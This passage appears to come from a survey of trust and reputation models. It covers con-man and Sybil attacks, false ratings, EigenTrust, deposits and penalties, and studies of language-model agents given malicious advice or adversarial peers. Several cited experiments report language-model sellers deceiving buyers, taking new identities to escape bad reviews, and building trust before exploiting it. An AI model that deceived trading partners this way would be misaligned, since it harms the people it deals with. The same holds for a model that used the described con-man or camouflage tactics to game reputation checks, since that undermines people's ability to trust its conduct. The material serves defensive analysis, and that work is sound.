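This pattern looks more like a judgement of relevance than a mistake, since skill at forecasting rivers is poor evidence of knowledge about ghosts. All six models also gave the better forecaster's record less weight on questions about natural causes when the forecaster credited it to a river spirit instead of a measuring post. The experiment used only eight pairs of claims, and the village test used only one response per prompt.

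### Advisers who mean to mislead

People discount advice from someone who profits from it, as the Bayesian model of motivated advice predicts. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wu and colleagues (2025) found that language models can do this almost ideally in controlled tests but less well with realistic text such as online advertisements.

Robinson and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the adviser's aim is hidden. Six frontier models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, choose the best deal among listings that included a scam, or pick the code change that fixed a security flaw. Another model sent them suggestions. Without advice, the six models succeeded about 71% of the time. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice lowered it to roughly 31%.

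The models could usually tell good suggestions from bad when asked. On a scale from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), they rated malicious suggestions −0.47 on average and helpful ones 0.54. But when choosing what to do, they either didn't make this assessment or didn't act on it.

The researchers tried two remedies. Under malicious advice, a warning that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18 points, and a "vigilance harness" recovered 36. The harness prompts the model separately for what the adviser wants it to do, how good that action is, and what it would do without advice. A formula uses the model's rating of the action to update a trust score for the adviser, and the agent follows the advice only if this score exceeds the agent's own estimated success rate.

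The harness also reduced success under helpful advice by 17 points, leaving it at about 74%. Agents therefore did almost as well, or as badly, as they would have done with no adviser at all. The settings help explain why. The trust score starts at 0.5, and after one suggestion rated *v* it becomes

0.5 + 0.25 × v × |v|.

An agent that succeeds 70% of the time on its own will override its first choice only if it rates the suggestion above about 0.9. On average across the three tasks, the harness does better than following advice as usual only if more than about a third of advisers are malicious.

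### Estimating reliability and applying it

Models fail to estimate reliability mainly when doing so takes difficult knowledge or reasoning. They were often wrong about real news sites, and they rarely spotted an impossible figure in a marketing claim, even when they reviewed it alone. In other cases, models failed to act on what they had been told or could judge about a source. Some small models followed a source described as never right, and some agents took malicious advice that they could rate as harmful.

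Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, most directly separated judging which source is more reliable from favouring its answer. They gave models two sources that disagreed about a fact, one of which had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The beta formula puts their reliabilities at 0.8 and 0.5, so if one of them must be right, there is an 80% probability that it is the first. They asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which answer it supported. Then they swapped the two histories. The last column shows how far the swap shifted the models' choices towards the source that now had the better record.

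| Model | Identified the better record | Shift in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

These models had nearly the same knowledge of the sources but differed greatly in how they used it. GPT-5.4 did respond strongly to another feature, whether several reports rested on independent observations. GPT-6 Sol's result shows that a current model can fully apply a source's track record when the prompt lays it out.

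The researchers also strengthened a model's weak response to the sources' histories without adding evidence. For Qwen3.5-27B, swapping the histories shifted choices by 1 point. Restating the relevant facts just before the question raised this to 26 points, and organising the facts by source and adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64. The same changes had almost no effect on how a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, used the histories, although it could usually identify which source had the better history.

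## Can a partner build up trust in order to abuse it?

An agent can use a partner's track record correctly and still lose heavily if the partner built that record in order to be trusted. Most trust models treat a partner's conduct as a matter of chance, but a partner who knows that the agent keeps a record can behave well on purpose and save its betrayals for the deals where it gains the most from them.

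### The con-man attack

In a **con-man attack**, a partner behaves well until the agent trusts it, betrays the agent once, wins the trust back and repeats the cycle. *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents* (Salehi-Abari and White, 2010) proves that a partner can do this forever against beta-type models, including the beta reputation system and TRAVOS, and against Regret, FIRE and an early rule by Yu and Singh.

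For beta-type models, suppose the partner wants the estimate to stand at a level *T* each time it betrays the agent. Let *N* be the number of outcomes in the log plus the two imaginary ones, so that *TN* of them are good. The betrayal adds one bad outcome, and θ good acts then add θ good ones. The estimate is back at *T* when

(TN + θ) / (N + 1 + θ) = T,

which gives

θ = T / (1 − T).

The partner therefore needs 4 good acts per betrayal to stay at 0.8, 9 to stay at 0.9 and 19 to stay at 0.95. These numbers don't depend on *N*, so they don't rise however often the partner has betrayed the agent before. The partner also doesn't need to know the model's settings.

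For example, a seller with three good outcomes and no bad ones has a trust estimate of 0.8. If it cheats once, the estimate falls to 0.67, and four honest sales bring it back to 0.8. Cheating again lowers the estimate only to 0.73, because the record is longer. Once the record holds 98 outcomes, cheating lowers the estimate from 0.80 to 0.79, which a buyer would hardly notice.

The attack still works when an agent forgets old evidence, and in FIRE, faster forgetting makes it easier. To stay at 0.8 on FIRE's scale from −1 to +1, a partner needs about 8 good acts per betrayal when ratings fade slowly (a time setting of 32) and between 4 and 5 when they fade fast (a setting of 4). In a beta model, forgetting protects the agent somewhat, because the imaginary failure in the prior never fades. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the partner needs 5 good acts per betrayal instead of 4 to keep a trust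 score of 0.8, and 17 instead of 9 to keep a score of 0.9.

### Why an accurate estimate doesn't help

A partner who repeats this cycle at 0.8 betrays the agent in one deal out of five, so the estimate matches how often the partner performs. If every deal had the same stakes, the agent wouldn't lose by trusting the partner. The delivery robot relies on a doorman when its estimate exceeds *L* / (*G* + *L*). Substituting that threshold into the formula gives θ = *L* / *G*. On the ordinary errand, the doorman gives two good directions, which save 10 minutes each, for every bad one, which wastes 20, so the robot breaks even.

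The harm comes from the partner choosing which deal to betray. Suppose goods are worth 30% more to a buyer than their price. An honest $10 sale then leaves the buyer $3 better off, and a theft leaves it $10 worse off. At any price, buying is profitable on average if the estimate of the seller's honesty exceeds 10/13, or about 0.77, so an estimate of 0.8 is high enough. The seller makes four honest sales at $10, then takes $500 for a fifth item and sends nothing. The buyer has gained $12 and lost $500, and four more small honest sales will restore the seller's estimate. If the seller had instead cheated on one of the five sales at random, the beta estimate would be the same, but the buyer would have come out about $22 ahead on average.

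The theorem assumes that the victim keeps dealing. In Salehi-Abari and White's simulations, the victim copied the con-man's last move and ignored its own trust estimate. A buyer who refused to deal with anyone whose trust was below 0.8 would have stopped after the first theft in the example. However, a seller in a large market can rebuild a shared reputation by dealing with other buyers, or with the same buyer if that buyer accepts less trusted sellers for small purchases.

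### Making trust harder to regain

Salehi-Abari and White's remedy, called AER, makes each betrayal more expensive than the last. It starts from Yu and Singh's early rule, in which a good act closes a fraction α of the gap between a partner's trust and full trust, and a number *b* sets the size of the fall after a betrayal. The good acts needed to recover are

θ = ln(1 − b) / ln(1 − α).

With α at 0.1 and *b* at 0.2, this is 2.1, so three good acts are enough every time. AER changes both numbers after each betrayal:

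α ← α × (1 − b)
b ← b + γ × (1 − b).

Trust therefore rises more slowly and falls further. With γ at 0.1, the partner needs 4 good acts after the first betrayal, then 8, 15, 30 and 66 after the next four.

AER doesn't distinguish mistakes from betrayals, so it penalizes honest partners who make mistakes just as heavily. Suppose a well-meaning partner fails on average once in every 50 dealings. After the fifth failure it needs 66 good acts to recover, so it will usually fail again first. After the tenth it needs more than 13,000. The penalty never eases, whereas a beta model's estimate would settle at about 0.98, which is accurate.

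AER also doesn't account for the value of each deal. After gaining the buyer's trust, a seller could still steal $500 five times by making 57 honest $10 sales in between, and then abandon the account.

### Profits from cheating in a simulated market

*Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) measured how much such tactics earn in a simulated market with 100 buyers, 750 sellers and 1,000 products. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated on half their sales at random, and a third followed a deliberate strategy. Sellers earned a quarter of the price on an honest sale and the whole price when they cheated, so cheating once earned as much as four honest sales of the same item. Buyers always reported their experiences truthfully, and every buyer received every report.

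Kerr and Cohen tested five systems. In Tran and Cohen's system, buyers learn only from their own purchases. The beta reputation system, TRAVOS and a model by Yu and Singh also use other buyers' reports. In Basic Trunits, Kerr and Cohen's own earlier design, the market operator makes sellers put up "trust units" in proportion to the value of each sale. Sellers gain units by being honest and forfeit the ones they put up if they cheat.

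The table shows the average profit of a cheating seller as a percentage of an honest seller's profit over the last 500 of 1,000 days.

| Seller's strategy | Tran and Cohen | Beta | TRAVOS | Yu and Singh | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat at random | 122% | 63% | 58% | 82% | 0% |
| Exploit delayed feedback | 139% | 59% | 74% | 270% | 101% |
| Exploit unequal stakes | 146% | 126% | 225% | 200% | 35% |
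| Re-enter under new names | 5,573% | 229% | 310% | 263% | 292% |
| Combine the strategies | 6,765% | 288% | 613% | 723% | 578% |

Random cheating was less profitable than honesty in four of the five systems. Researchers usually test their models against random cheats, which makes the models look safer than they are.

Buyers discovered a theft only after 14 days. Sellers exploiting this delay were honest for 45 days, cheated for 15 and then opened new accounts. The beta system and TRAVOS performed well against this attack, because buyers had found reliable sellers in the meantime and preferred them to newcomers.

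Some sellers exploited unequal stakes by being honest in small sales and cheating in large ones, while maintaining a minimum ratio of honest sales. TRAVOS did worse than the beta system against these sellers. A TRAVOS buyer with enough experience of a seller stops asking others about it, so it misses their warnings when the seller starts to cheat.

Re-entry was the simplest strategy and beat every system. The seller cheated from its first sale and replaced its account after a while. It also advertised products it couldn't supply, which made honest sellers harder for buyers to find. The damage was greatest in Tran and Cohen's system, where a buyer has no warning about a seller it hasn't met before.

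An attacker using the combined strategy ran several attacks at once through separate accounts, without knowing which system the market used. The strategy excluded the tactic of selling honestly but listing the same goods under many accounts, because that tactic alone earned three to five times an honest seller's profit.

Kerr and Cohen describe sellers leaving the market as a further weakness but didn't test it separately. A seller who is about to leave no longer needs a good reputation. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Cabral and Hortaçsu in which negative feedback about eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left.

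The simulated market was unusually favourable to cheats in some ways, since new accounts were free and two-thirds of the sellers were dishonest. Profits would probably be smaller in a market that checks identities. On the other hand, Kerr and Cohen chose the attacks' settings arbitrarily and did not try to improve them, and real buyers sometimes lie in their reports.

### Making betrayal unprofitable

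A market can also reduce what a seller gains by cheating. The simplest way is to weight each outcome by its price. To keep a score of 0.8 after a $500 theft, a seller then needs $2,000 of honest sales instead of $40. Basic Trunits weights by value, which is why exploiting unequal stakes earned so little under that system. But price doesn't always measure the harm. The doorman's directions are free whatever the robot carries, though bad directions can do more harm when it carries a blood sample than when it carries a parcel.

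To discourage re-entry, Nojoumian (2017), in *Rational Trust Modeling*, adds a bonus for the age of an account:

new trust = old trust ± μ + ρ × age,

with a plus sign before μ after a good act and a minus sign after a betrayal. A seller who returns under a new name loses the bonus and has to build it up again. Nojoumian's example has the age recover in five equal steps, which puts the total loss at 1.5 × ρ × age. Honesty pays if this exceeds what the seller gains by cheating beyond the ordinary loss of trust.

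The condition always fails for a new account, because its age is zero. The formula also adds the bonus after a betrayal. If ρ × age is as large as μ, an old account can therefore cheat without losing any trust, which is the opposite of what the designer wants. Nojoumian offers the formula as an illustration and didn't test it.

Deposits work even against a seller who plans to leave. In the market that Lei and colleagues simulated, a good item costs $4 to make and a poor one $2, and anything advertised as good sells for $8. An honest sale of a good item earns $4, and passing off a poor item as good earns $6. The seller can back its claim with an $8 deposit, which it loses if a buyer challenges the claim and proves it false. If buyers challenge a fraction *p* of false claims, cheating earns

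6 − 8p,

which is less than $4 when *p* exceeds a quarter. The seller's future doesn't enter the calculation, so the deposit deters cheating as much in the last deal as in the first. If buyers detected only one false claim in a hundred, though, the deposit would have to exceed $200 to deter a seller from gaining an extra $2.

Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on the language model GPT-4o, traded in this market for ten rounds. With ratings alone, about 46 of 357 sales were deceptive. When sellers could also offer deposits, about 14 of 462 were, and both sellers and buyers earned more. This was a weak test of ratings, because every listed item sold, so bad ratings didn't lose sellers any sales. Deposits made little difference when the researchers told sellers that competitors were cutting prices: there were 8 deceptive sales with deposits and 10 with ratings alone.

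A deposit requires somebody to establish afterwards whether the claim was true. Often a market operator sees only complaints, some of them mistaken. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a reputation penalty for that case:

penalty = c × (1 + λ × reputation) × (complaint rate − τ),

with no penalty when the complaint rate is below τ. In their simulation, 5% of satisfied buyers complained by mistake, and τ was 7.5%. With λ at about 3.6, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much for the same excess complaints as one with none. Yang and colleagues made the penalty rise in this way because they assumed that buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully.

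Allowing for mistaken complaints avoids much of AER's harm to honest partners. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 96% under the beta reputation system and 89% without the allowance. But a seller who lies just rarely enough to stay below τ goes unpunished. Yang and colleagues calculated that the harm from such a seller is small when complaints are informative, but grows more than fivefold if mistaken complaints become four times as common.

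The sellers were language models that wrote product listings. The penalty alone hardly changed how often they invented product features. They became more honest when a fall in their rating also triggered a note with an instruction to reconsider their behavior. If the note stayed in memory, the share of added claims that were false fell by about 60 percentage points for two open models, 17 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 34 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The penalty still protected buyers from sellers that didn't respond, because a lower rating reduced those sellers' sales.

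### Language models as strategic sellers

Some language models will cheat strangers when asked to. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tested ten models on a scam in which the seller offers a free item and collects a delivery fee. In 472 of 1,200 conversations, the model playing the seller recognised the scam, and in 133 of those it took the money anyway. These were single encounters, so they don't show whether a model would build up a reputation before cheating.

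Lei and colleagues looked for such planning by interviewing their sellers, which had instructions to maximise profit but not to cheat. Every seller said it would sell poor goods in a final round. In 63% of answers, sellers said they would take a new identity to escape bad reviews, and in 43% they said they would exploit buyers' ignorance at the start. The questions were hypothetical, and some were leading. In the one about new identities, the seller already had many bad reviews for fraud. But sellers also took new identities during the runs, re-entering the market about 11 times per run.

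In principle, a known final round can undermine reputation from the beginning. If a market closes after round 16, a seller has no reason to be honest in that round. Buyers expect this, so honesty in round 15 can't earn their trust for round 16, and the same reasoning applies to round 14 and every earlier round. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tested reputation over 16 rounds with GPT-5.1 agents. Four experts sold cheap or expensive treatments to four consumers who couldn't tell which one they needed.

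Letting consumers recognise experts from earlier rounds had only small and inconsistent effects on fraud. Consumers mostly chose on price and did little to reward honesty, so this result doesn't show that the agents reasoned backwards from the last round. Instructing experts to value everyone's total payoff reduced fraud much more than recognition did. In a separate single-round market, where experts couldn't build reputations, a rule requiring them to solve the consumer's problem led every consumer to take part.

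Sellers that are software can also change completely without changing their names. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ran markets of 100 language model agents for 30 simulated days, then put a model under test in charge of 20 of the agents for another week. These 20 kept their histories and inventories, but in one condition they received new instructions to exploit other traders.

Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the tested sellers' agreed deals went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. Under the new instructions, the figure was 33.4%. It rose from 14% to 55% for GPT-5.4, but only from 13% to 16% for GPT-5.5. The platform's recorded completion rate barely changed, from 86% to 83%, because the platform counted a deal as complete once both sides had confirmed it.

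Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent. The researchers then recalculated the results, assuming that buyers who inspected the goods would notice these problems and refuse to buy. Earnings came to about $18 under either set of instructions, so inspection would have removed nearly all the gain from cheating.

### How to read a clean record

A long clean record can even be evidence against a partner. Suppose 90% of sellers are honest but make a mistake in 1% of deals, and 10% are con-men who never fail in a small deal and always steal in a large one. After 100 small deals without a fault, the beta estimate is 101/102, or 0.99. But an honest seller has only a 37% chance of such a faultless run, while a con-man is certain to have one. The probability that this seller is a con-man has therefore risen from 10% to

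0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.37) ≈ 23%,

and the chance that the first large deal goes well is only 76%.

The record is still good evidence that the seller can deliver. It also shows that the seller passed up 100 chances to steal a small amount. A buyer can reasonably expect it to pass up another chance of the same size, provided that the same person or program still runs the account and expects to go on trading. Honest $500 sales are better evidence about the next $500 sale than any number of $10 sales, though a patient seller may still be waiting to cheat on a $5,000 sale.

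The agent can also make a partner's record more informative by hiding the stakes. If the delivery robot never tells the doorman what it is carrying, he can't choose to misdirect it only when it has the blood sample, so his record with ordinary parcels applies to the blood sample too.

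## How well do the models withstand false reports, fake identities and collusion?

An agent that listens to witnesses can go wrong about a partner whose conduct never changes. Suppose five couriers have each dealt with a doorman ten times, and each truthfully reports eight good outcomes and two bad ones. If the delivery robot pools the reports at face value, its trust estimate is

(40 + 1) / (50 + 2) ≈ 0.79,

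which is high enough for the ordinary errand. Somebody with a grudge against the doorman then sends five more witnesses, who each invent ten bad outcomes. The estimate becomes

(40 + 1) / (100 + 2) ≈ 0.40,

and the robot stops following good directions. A single liar would have been enough, because ten invented failures lower the estimate to 0.66, just under the threshold of 0.67.

This attack is called **false blame**, or "bad mouthing". Its opposite is **false praise**, or "ballot stuffing". If the five couriers had each truthfully reported two good outcomes and eight bad ones, the estimate would be 0.21. Eight liars reporting ten invented successes each would raise it to 0.69. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, by Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, notes that a system can rule out false blame by counting only good reports, but honest members then cannot warn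 others about someone who arranges praise for himself.

Discounting and TRAVOS protect the robot as long as the liars are strangers or have a record of lying. Attackers can get round both through **camouflage**, reporting honestly until the robot trusts them and then lying. Filtering out unusual reports doesn't require a record of each reporter's past, but it depends on an honest majority. If there were seven liars instead of five, a filter with a cutoff at 1% in each tail would reject the five honest reports and keep the false ones.

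In a **Sybil attack**, one party creates many false identities and sends reports from all of them, so it needs no accomplices. Checking passwords or signatures doesn't prevent this. *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models* explains that a buyer can be certain it is dealing with the intended account and still not know that the same seller owns another one.

### Trust that spreads from peer to peer

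An agent could give more weight to witnesses whom other reputable parties trust. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina applied this idea to file-sharing networks, where malicious peers upload fake or corrupt files. Each peer scores every other peer by subtracting the number of bad downloads it got from that peer from the number of good ones, and replaces negative scores with zero. It then divides each score by the sum of all its scores, so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1. Without this division, a malicious peer could give its accomplices arbitrarily high scores.

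The system then weights each peer's opinions by the trust that the peer itself has earned:

new trust in *k* = sum over all peers *j* of (trust in *j* × share of *j*'s trust that goes to *k*).

The definition is circular, so the system starts from a rough guess and repeats the calculation until the values stop changing. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, this took fewer than ten rounds.

A group of colluders can exploit this calculation. Suppose Ann gives all her trust to Bob, and Bob gives 90% of his to Ann and 10% to Xavier, who once sent him a good file. Xavier and his accomplice Yves trust only each other. In every round, some trust passes from Bob to Xavier and none comes back, so the two colluders eventually hold all the trust.

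EigenTrust prevents this with a few **pre-trusted peers**, such as the network's designers, who receive a fixed fraction *a* of all trust in every round:

new trust = (1 − *a*) × (the sum above) + *a* × (the peer's share of pre-assigned trust).

If Ann is the only pre-trusted peer and *a* is 0.2, the trust values settle at 0.47 for Ann, 0.38 for Bob, 0.08 for Xavier and 0.07 for Yves. The colluders, Xavier and Yves, together hold 15% of the trust. Adding a thousand false identities to their group wouldn't increase that total, because all their trust still comes through Bob. The method fails if a pre-trusted peer joins the colluders, so Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing very few pre-trusted peers.

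Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network in which 40% of peers colluded and always sent bad files. About 87% of downloads were bad when peers chose sources at random, and about 10% when they used EigenTrust. EigenTrust's rate was almost the same without collusion, and the researchers attributed most of those bad downloads to honest peers' occasional mistakes. The system still performed well when 70% of peers were malicious, but the researchers assumed the trust values were computed correctly. In the real design, peers compute each other's values and settle disagreements by majority vote, so a group with more than 40% of the network could corrupt the values.

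Attackers did better when they also sent some good files. When 20 malicious peers in a network of 73 sent good files half the time, 28% of all downloads were bad. Attackers were more efficient still when some of them acted as "spies", who sent only good files and gave all the trust they earned to partners who sent only bad ones. For about 500 good uploads, this produced about 5,000 bad downloads, twice as many as when each attacker mixed good and bad files. The spies exploited EigenTrust's assumption that peers who send good files also give honest opinions.

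The resulting values are also hard to use outside the network. They are shares of a fixed total, so the delivery robot couldn't compare them with its threshold of 0.67. A peer with a terrible record can score zero, the same as a peer nobody has met.

### Which reputation functions can resist Sybil attacks

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no symmetric reputation function can resist Sybil attacks unless it gives everyone the same score, which makes reputation useless. A function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the parties are. A seller with a low score can create a false copy of every member of the market and have the copies rate each other exactly as the real members do. The copy of the top seller then has the same pattern of ratings as the original, so a symmetric function must give both the same score, and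 the attacker controls the copy.

An asymmetric function measures reputation from a particular starting point, such as the robot deciding whom to trust. Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which asymmetric functions based on paths or flows of trust can resist the attack. In a flow-based version, each person's trust in another is like a pipe with a limited capacity, and a stranger's reputation is the largest amount that can flow from the robot to the stranger. Suppose the robot trusts a courier up to 5 units, the courier trusts the attacker up to 2, and no other honest person trusts the attacker. None of the attacker's identities can score more than 2, however many the attacker creates.

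Each of them may still score 2, so a system that adds up their votes must also limit the total. A starting point isn't sufficient either. EigenTrust starts from its pre-trusted peers, yet Xavier can still gain by inventing Yves. In the example, his value would be only 0.03 if he had no accomplice and rated nobody, and inventing Yves raises it to 0.08. Later work has tried to identify which conditions are sufficient. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021) shows that an earlier impossibility result by Seuken and Parkes no longer holds under a more rigorous definition of when an attack benefits the attacker.

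### Why newcomers have to pay

EigenTrust chooses a download's source from the peers with zero trust 10% of the time, because otherwise they could never earn any. An attacker can add thousands of new identities to this group and discard each one after it sends a bad file. Honest newcomers then rarely get a chance to earn trust, because the fake identities far outnumber them.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked whether a community with free name changes could treat newcomers well. In each round of their model, members meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. After each round, a fraction α of the members leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives.

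If names are permanent, members can cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous round. But a defector can avoid this punishment by taking a new name if members can change names freely. The community could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any defection, but a single mistake or malicious member would then end cooperation for everyone.

A sturdier arrangement is for newcomers to "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates with an established member, who is allowed to defect in return some of the time. Abandoning a good name then costs more than a defection gains. Apart from losses due to mistakes, the average payoff per round in a large community is

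1 − α / (2 − α),

compared with 1 under permanent names. If a tenth of the members leave each round, the community loses about 5% of the possible benefit, and if a quarter leave, it loses 14%.

An established name must be worth more than a new one, or nobody would protect it. The least wasteful way to create that difference is to transfer value from newcomers to established members. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does substantially better than this when the population is large and members occasionally make mistakes. A similar transfer happens in online markets when a new seller has to accept lower prices or a new trader has to send goods first.

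An entry fee makes the dues explicit, but the right amount is hard to set because a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out a poor honest member. The researchers preferred to limit each person to one pseudonym per community. An intermediary checks who is applying and signs the new name without seeing it, much as someone could sign a paper inside a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Members keep their privacy but can't start again with a second name of this kind. For software agents, this works only if the intermediary can trace each agent to a person or company, since one company can run thousands of agents.

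### How much harm camouflage does

*Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2016) uses information theory to test the belief that camouflage is the most dangerous way to lie because the liar strikes when the agent trusts it most. A witness observes whether a trustee performed well or badly and sends the agent a rating. The agent knows what proportion of witnesses is honest but not whether this one is. Before the rating arrives, the agent has no idea what the witness saw, an uncertainty of 1 bit. The less of this uncertainty the rating removes, the more harmful the attack.

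If 80% of witnesses are honest and the rest always lie, a rating is correct 80% of the time and gives the agent 0.28 bits of information. If only half are honest, a rating is correct half the time and gives the agent no information.

The harm also depends on whether the agent later finds out if a rating was true. The table uses the paper's formulas to show how many of the five bits the agent learns from a witness who gives five ratings, when half of all witnesses are honest.

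| Attackers' strategy | Agent never learns the truth | Agent always learns the truth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Four honest ratings, then a lie | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| A lie every time | 0 | 4.0 |
| The most harmful strategy | 0 | 1.5 |

Camouflage does little harm by this measure because the witness gives the agent four true ratings before it lies. Constant lying works only against an agent that never checks, because one that checks can use the first rating to learn whether the witness lies, though nothing else, and then reverse a liar's later ratings.

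The most harmful strategy against the checking agent is close to random, because the agent can reverse the ratings of a consistent liar but cannot use random ones. The attacker's first rating is true with a probability of 48%. This probability falls after each true rating, so that the attacker lies at least once in five ratings. After its first lie, it answers at random.

Wang and colleagues also calculated when attackers can make ratings completely useless. Attackers need to make up at least half of the witnesses if the agent never learns the truth. If it always does, honest witnesses must make up no more than 1/2ⁿ of the total, where *n* is the number of ratings, or about 3% for five ratings. The researchers found the same limits numerically for agents whose checks are sometimes wrong but still better than chance.

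These limits are encouraging, but they apply to an ideal agent that knows the proportion of honest witnesses and the attackers' strategy. An ordinary trust model would extract less information from the same ratings. The measure also weights every rating equally. If four honest reports concern parcels and the lie concerns the doorman who will direct the robot with the blood sample, the agent has learned four bits out of five but may still lose far more than it gained. Camouflage can therefore cause a serious mistake even though it generally hides little information.

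### Groups of language models

Groups of language models that share answers face the same attacks, but an agent can read and judge a peer's reasoning, whereas the delivery robot has to follow a direction before judging it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, built a system called RAPS in which each agent passes its messages to the peers best suited to handle them. Every agent has a "watchdog", a language model that marks each incoming message as sound or faulty. The agent adds the marks to beta-style counts that fade with time. It can also ask other agents for their counts, and it compares each report with its own view:

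deviation = |reported mean − own mean| / √(reported variance + own variance).

If a witness's report deviates too much, the agent lowers its trust in the witness. The agent adds a report to its own counts, at reduced weight, if the report passes this test or comes from a witness it already trusts. Agents then route messages away from peers with poor reputations.

The researchers tested the system on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and told some agents to give misleading reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each method, including a standard debate in which agents read each other's answers and revise their own.

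| Honest and adversarial agents | Standard debate | RAPS without reputation | RAPS with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 85.0 | 86.9 | 88.2 |
| 4 and 1 | 78.4 | 83.7 | 87.6 |
| 3 and 2 | 62.1 | 69.3 | 84.3 |
| 2 and 3 | 30.7 | 33.3 | 83.0 |
| 5 and 5 | 47.7 | 53.6 | 86.3 |

Reputation made a large difference when most agents were adversarial, so this defence doesn't need an honest majority. The group of two honest and three adversarial agents scored 83.0, the same as a single agent reasoning step by step. Reputation kept the attackers from doing damage, but the group lost the benefit of working together.

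Much of the protection probably comes from the watchdog, which runs on the same model as the agents and can often detect wrong answers. It would help less on questions too hard for that model. The attackers gave misleading answers from the start, so the results are also weak evidence of resistance to camouflage. An attacker who had earned trust first would benefit from the rule that admits reports from trusted witnesses even when they fail the deviation test.

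Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, studied attackers who build up a reputation. In one of their examples, ten agents look for the centre of a circle. Seven give the right answer and three attackers give the same wrong one. If the attackers have each earned a reputation weight of 0.9 and the honest agents only 0.35 each, the wrong answer wins the weighted vote by 2.7 to 2.45, whereas a simple majority vote would have chosen the right one.

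MiniRep therefore adjusts each agent's historical weight by the quality of its current answer. It estimates quality from the answer's agreement with the other answers and from a small language model's assessment. A separate program checks for signs of manipulation. MiniRep also limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same underlying model, so that copies can't outvote everyone else.

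Three of the ten agents were malicious in every attack. The seven attacks included agreeing on one wrong answer, supporting it with different arguments, behaving well before starting to lie, and changing a single arithmetic step in an otherwise honest solution. The table compares MiniRep with the best of seven other methods, which included majority voting, the beta reputation system and EigenTrust.

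| Task and score | Best other method, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best other method, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, % correct | 59.25 | 66.75 | 54.37 | 61.95 |
| Programming, % correct | 79.50 | 77.75 | 77.92 | 78.15 |
| Labelling emotions, % exactly right | 21.50 | 21.75 | 19.59 | 21.16 |

MiniRep led by about 7.5 points in mathematics with or without an attack, so most of its lead came from picking better answers in general, not from resisting attackers. On the programming tasks, Zhang and colleagues looked separately at attackers who first built up trust. In eight such tests, MiniRep beat the best other method five times, by one to three points, and tied twice. Each test used 100 problems, so one point is one problem.

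Every method in these experiments combined the same stored answers, without debate between the agents. This made the comparison fair, but it meant attackers couldn't try to persuade honest agents to change their answers.

### What the defences need from outside

Suppose ten witnesses split into two groups of five, and each group calls the other liars. The reports would be the same whichever group was honest, so the agent cannot tell from the reports alone which group to believe. Every defence therefore has to rely on something besides the reports.

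| Defence | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Filtering out unusual reports | An honest majority |
| Checking witnesses' past reports | Outcomes the agent can verify, and names that last |
| EigenTrust | Honest pre-trusted peers, and a cost for creating names |
| Flow-based reputation | Links of real trust that attackers can't easily obtain |
| Dues and entry fees | Newcomers who can afford them |
| One pseudonym per person | An issuer that can check identities |
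| RAPS | A model that can recognise a bad answer |
| MiniRep | Lasting names, and a record of which agents share a model |

Two further remedies change what attackers can do or gain. A market can hide traders' names so that colluders can't find the trader they want to blame. This does less to stop false praise, because a seller can identify himself to his accomplices by an agreed signal, such as prices that end in a particular decimal. A market can also charge a commission on every sale. If the commission is more than a good rating is worth, inventing sales to collect praise loses money. But the commission only works if each rating must come from a recorded sale, and it doesn't stop a rival from buying once in order to complain.

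In the first example, the delivery robot can detect the liars most directly by following the doorman's directions and checking whether they are correct. The five liars each claim that he was wrong ten times in ten, which implies a success rate of about 1 in 12. At that rate, he would give three correct directions in a row less than once in a thousand tries, whereas he would do so about half the time if he is right eight times in ten. Three errands could therefore expose all the liars, whether there are five or two hundred. But the robot has to follow a doorman whose estimate is only 0.40, so it should try him on errands where a wrong turn does little harm.

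## Can an AI system learn how reliable its human teachers are?

The delivery robot could expose lying witnesses by following the doorman's directions and seeing where it ended up, but it has no such test when it is learning what people want. Suppose office workers tell it whether they would rather have a parcel brought to their desk during a meeting or held until afterwards. If two of them disagree, the robot can't find out who was right by going somewhere and checking.

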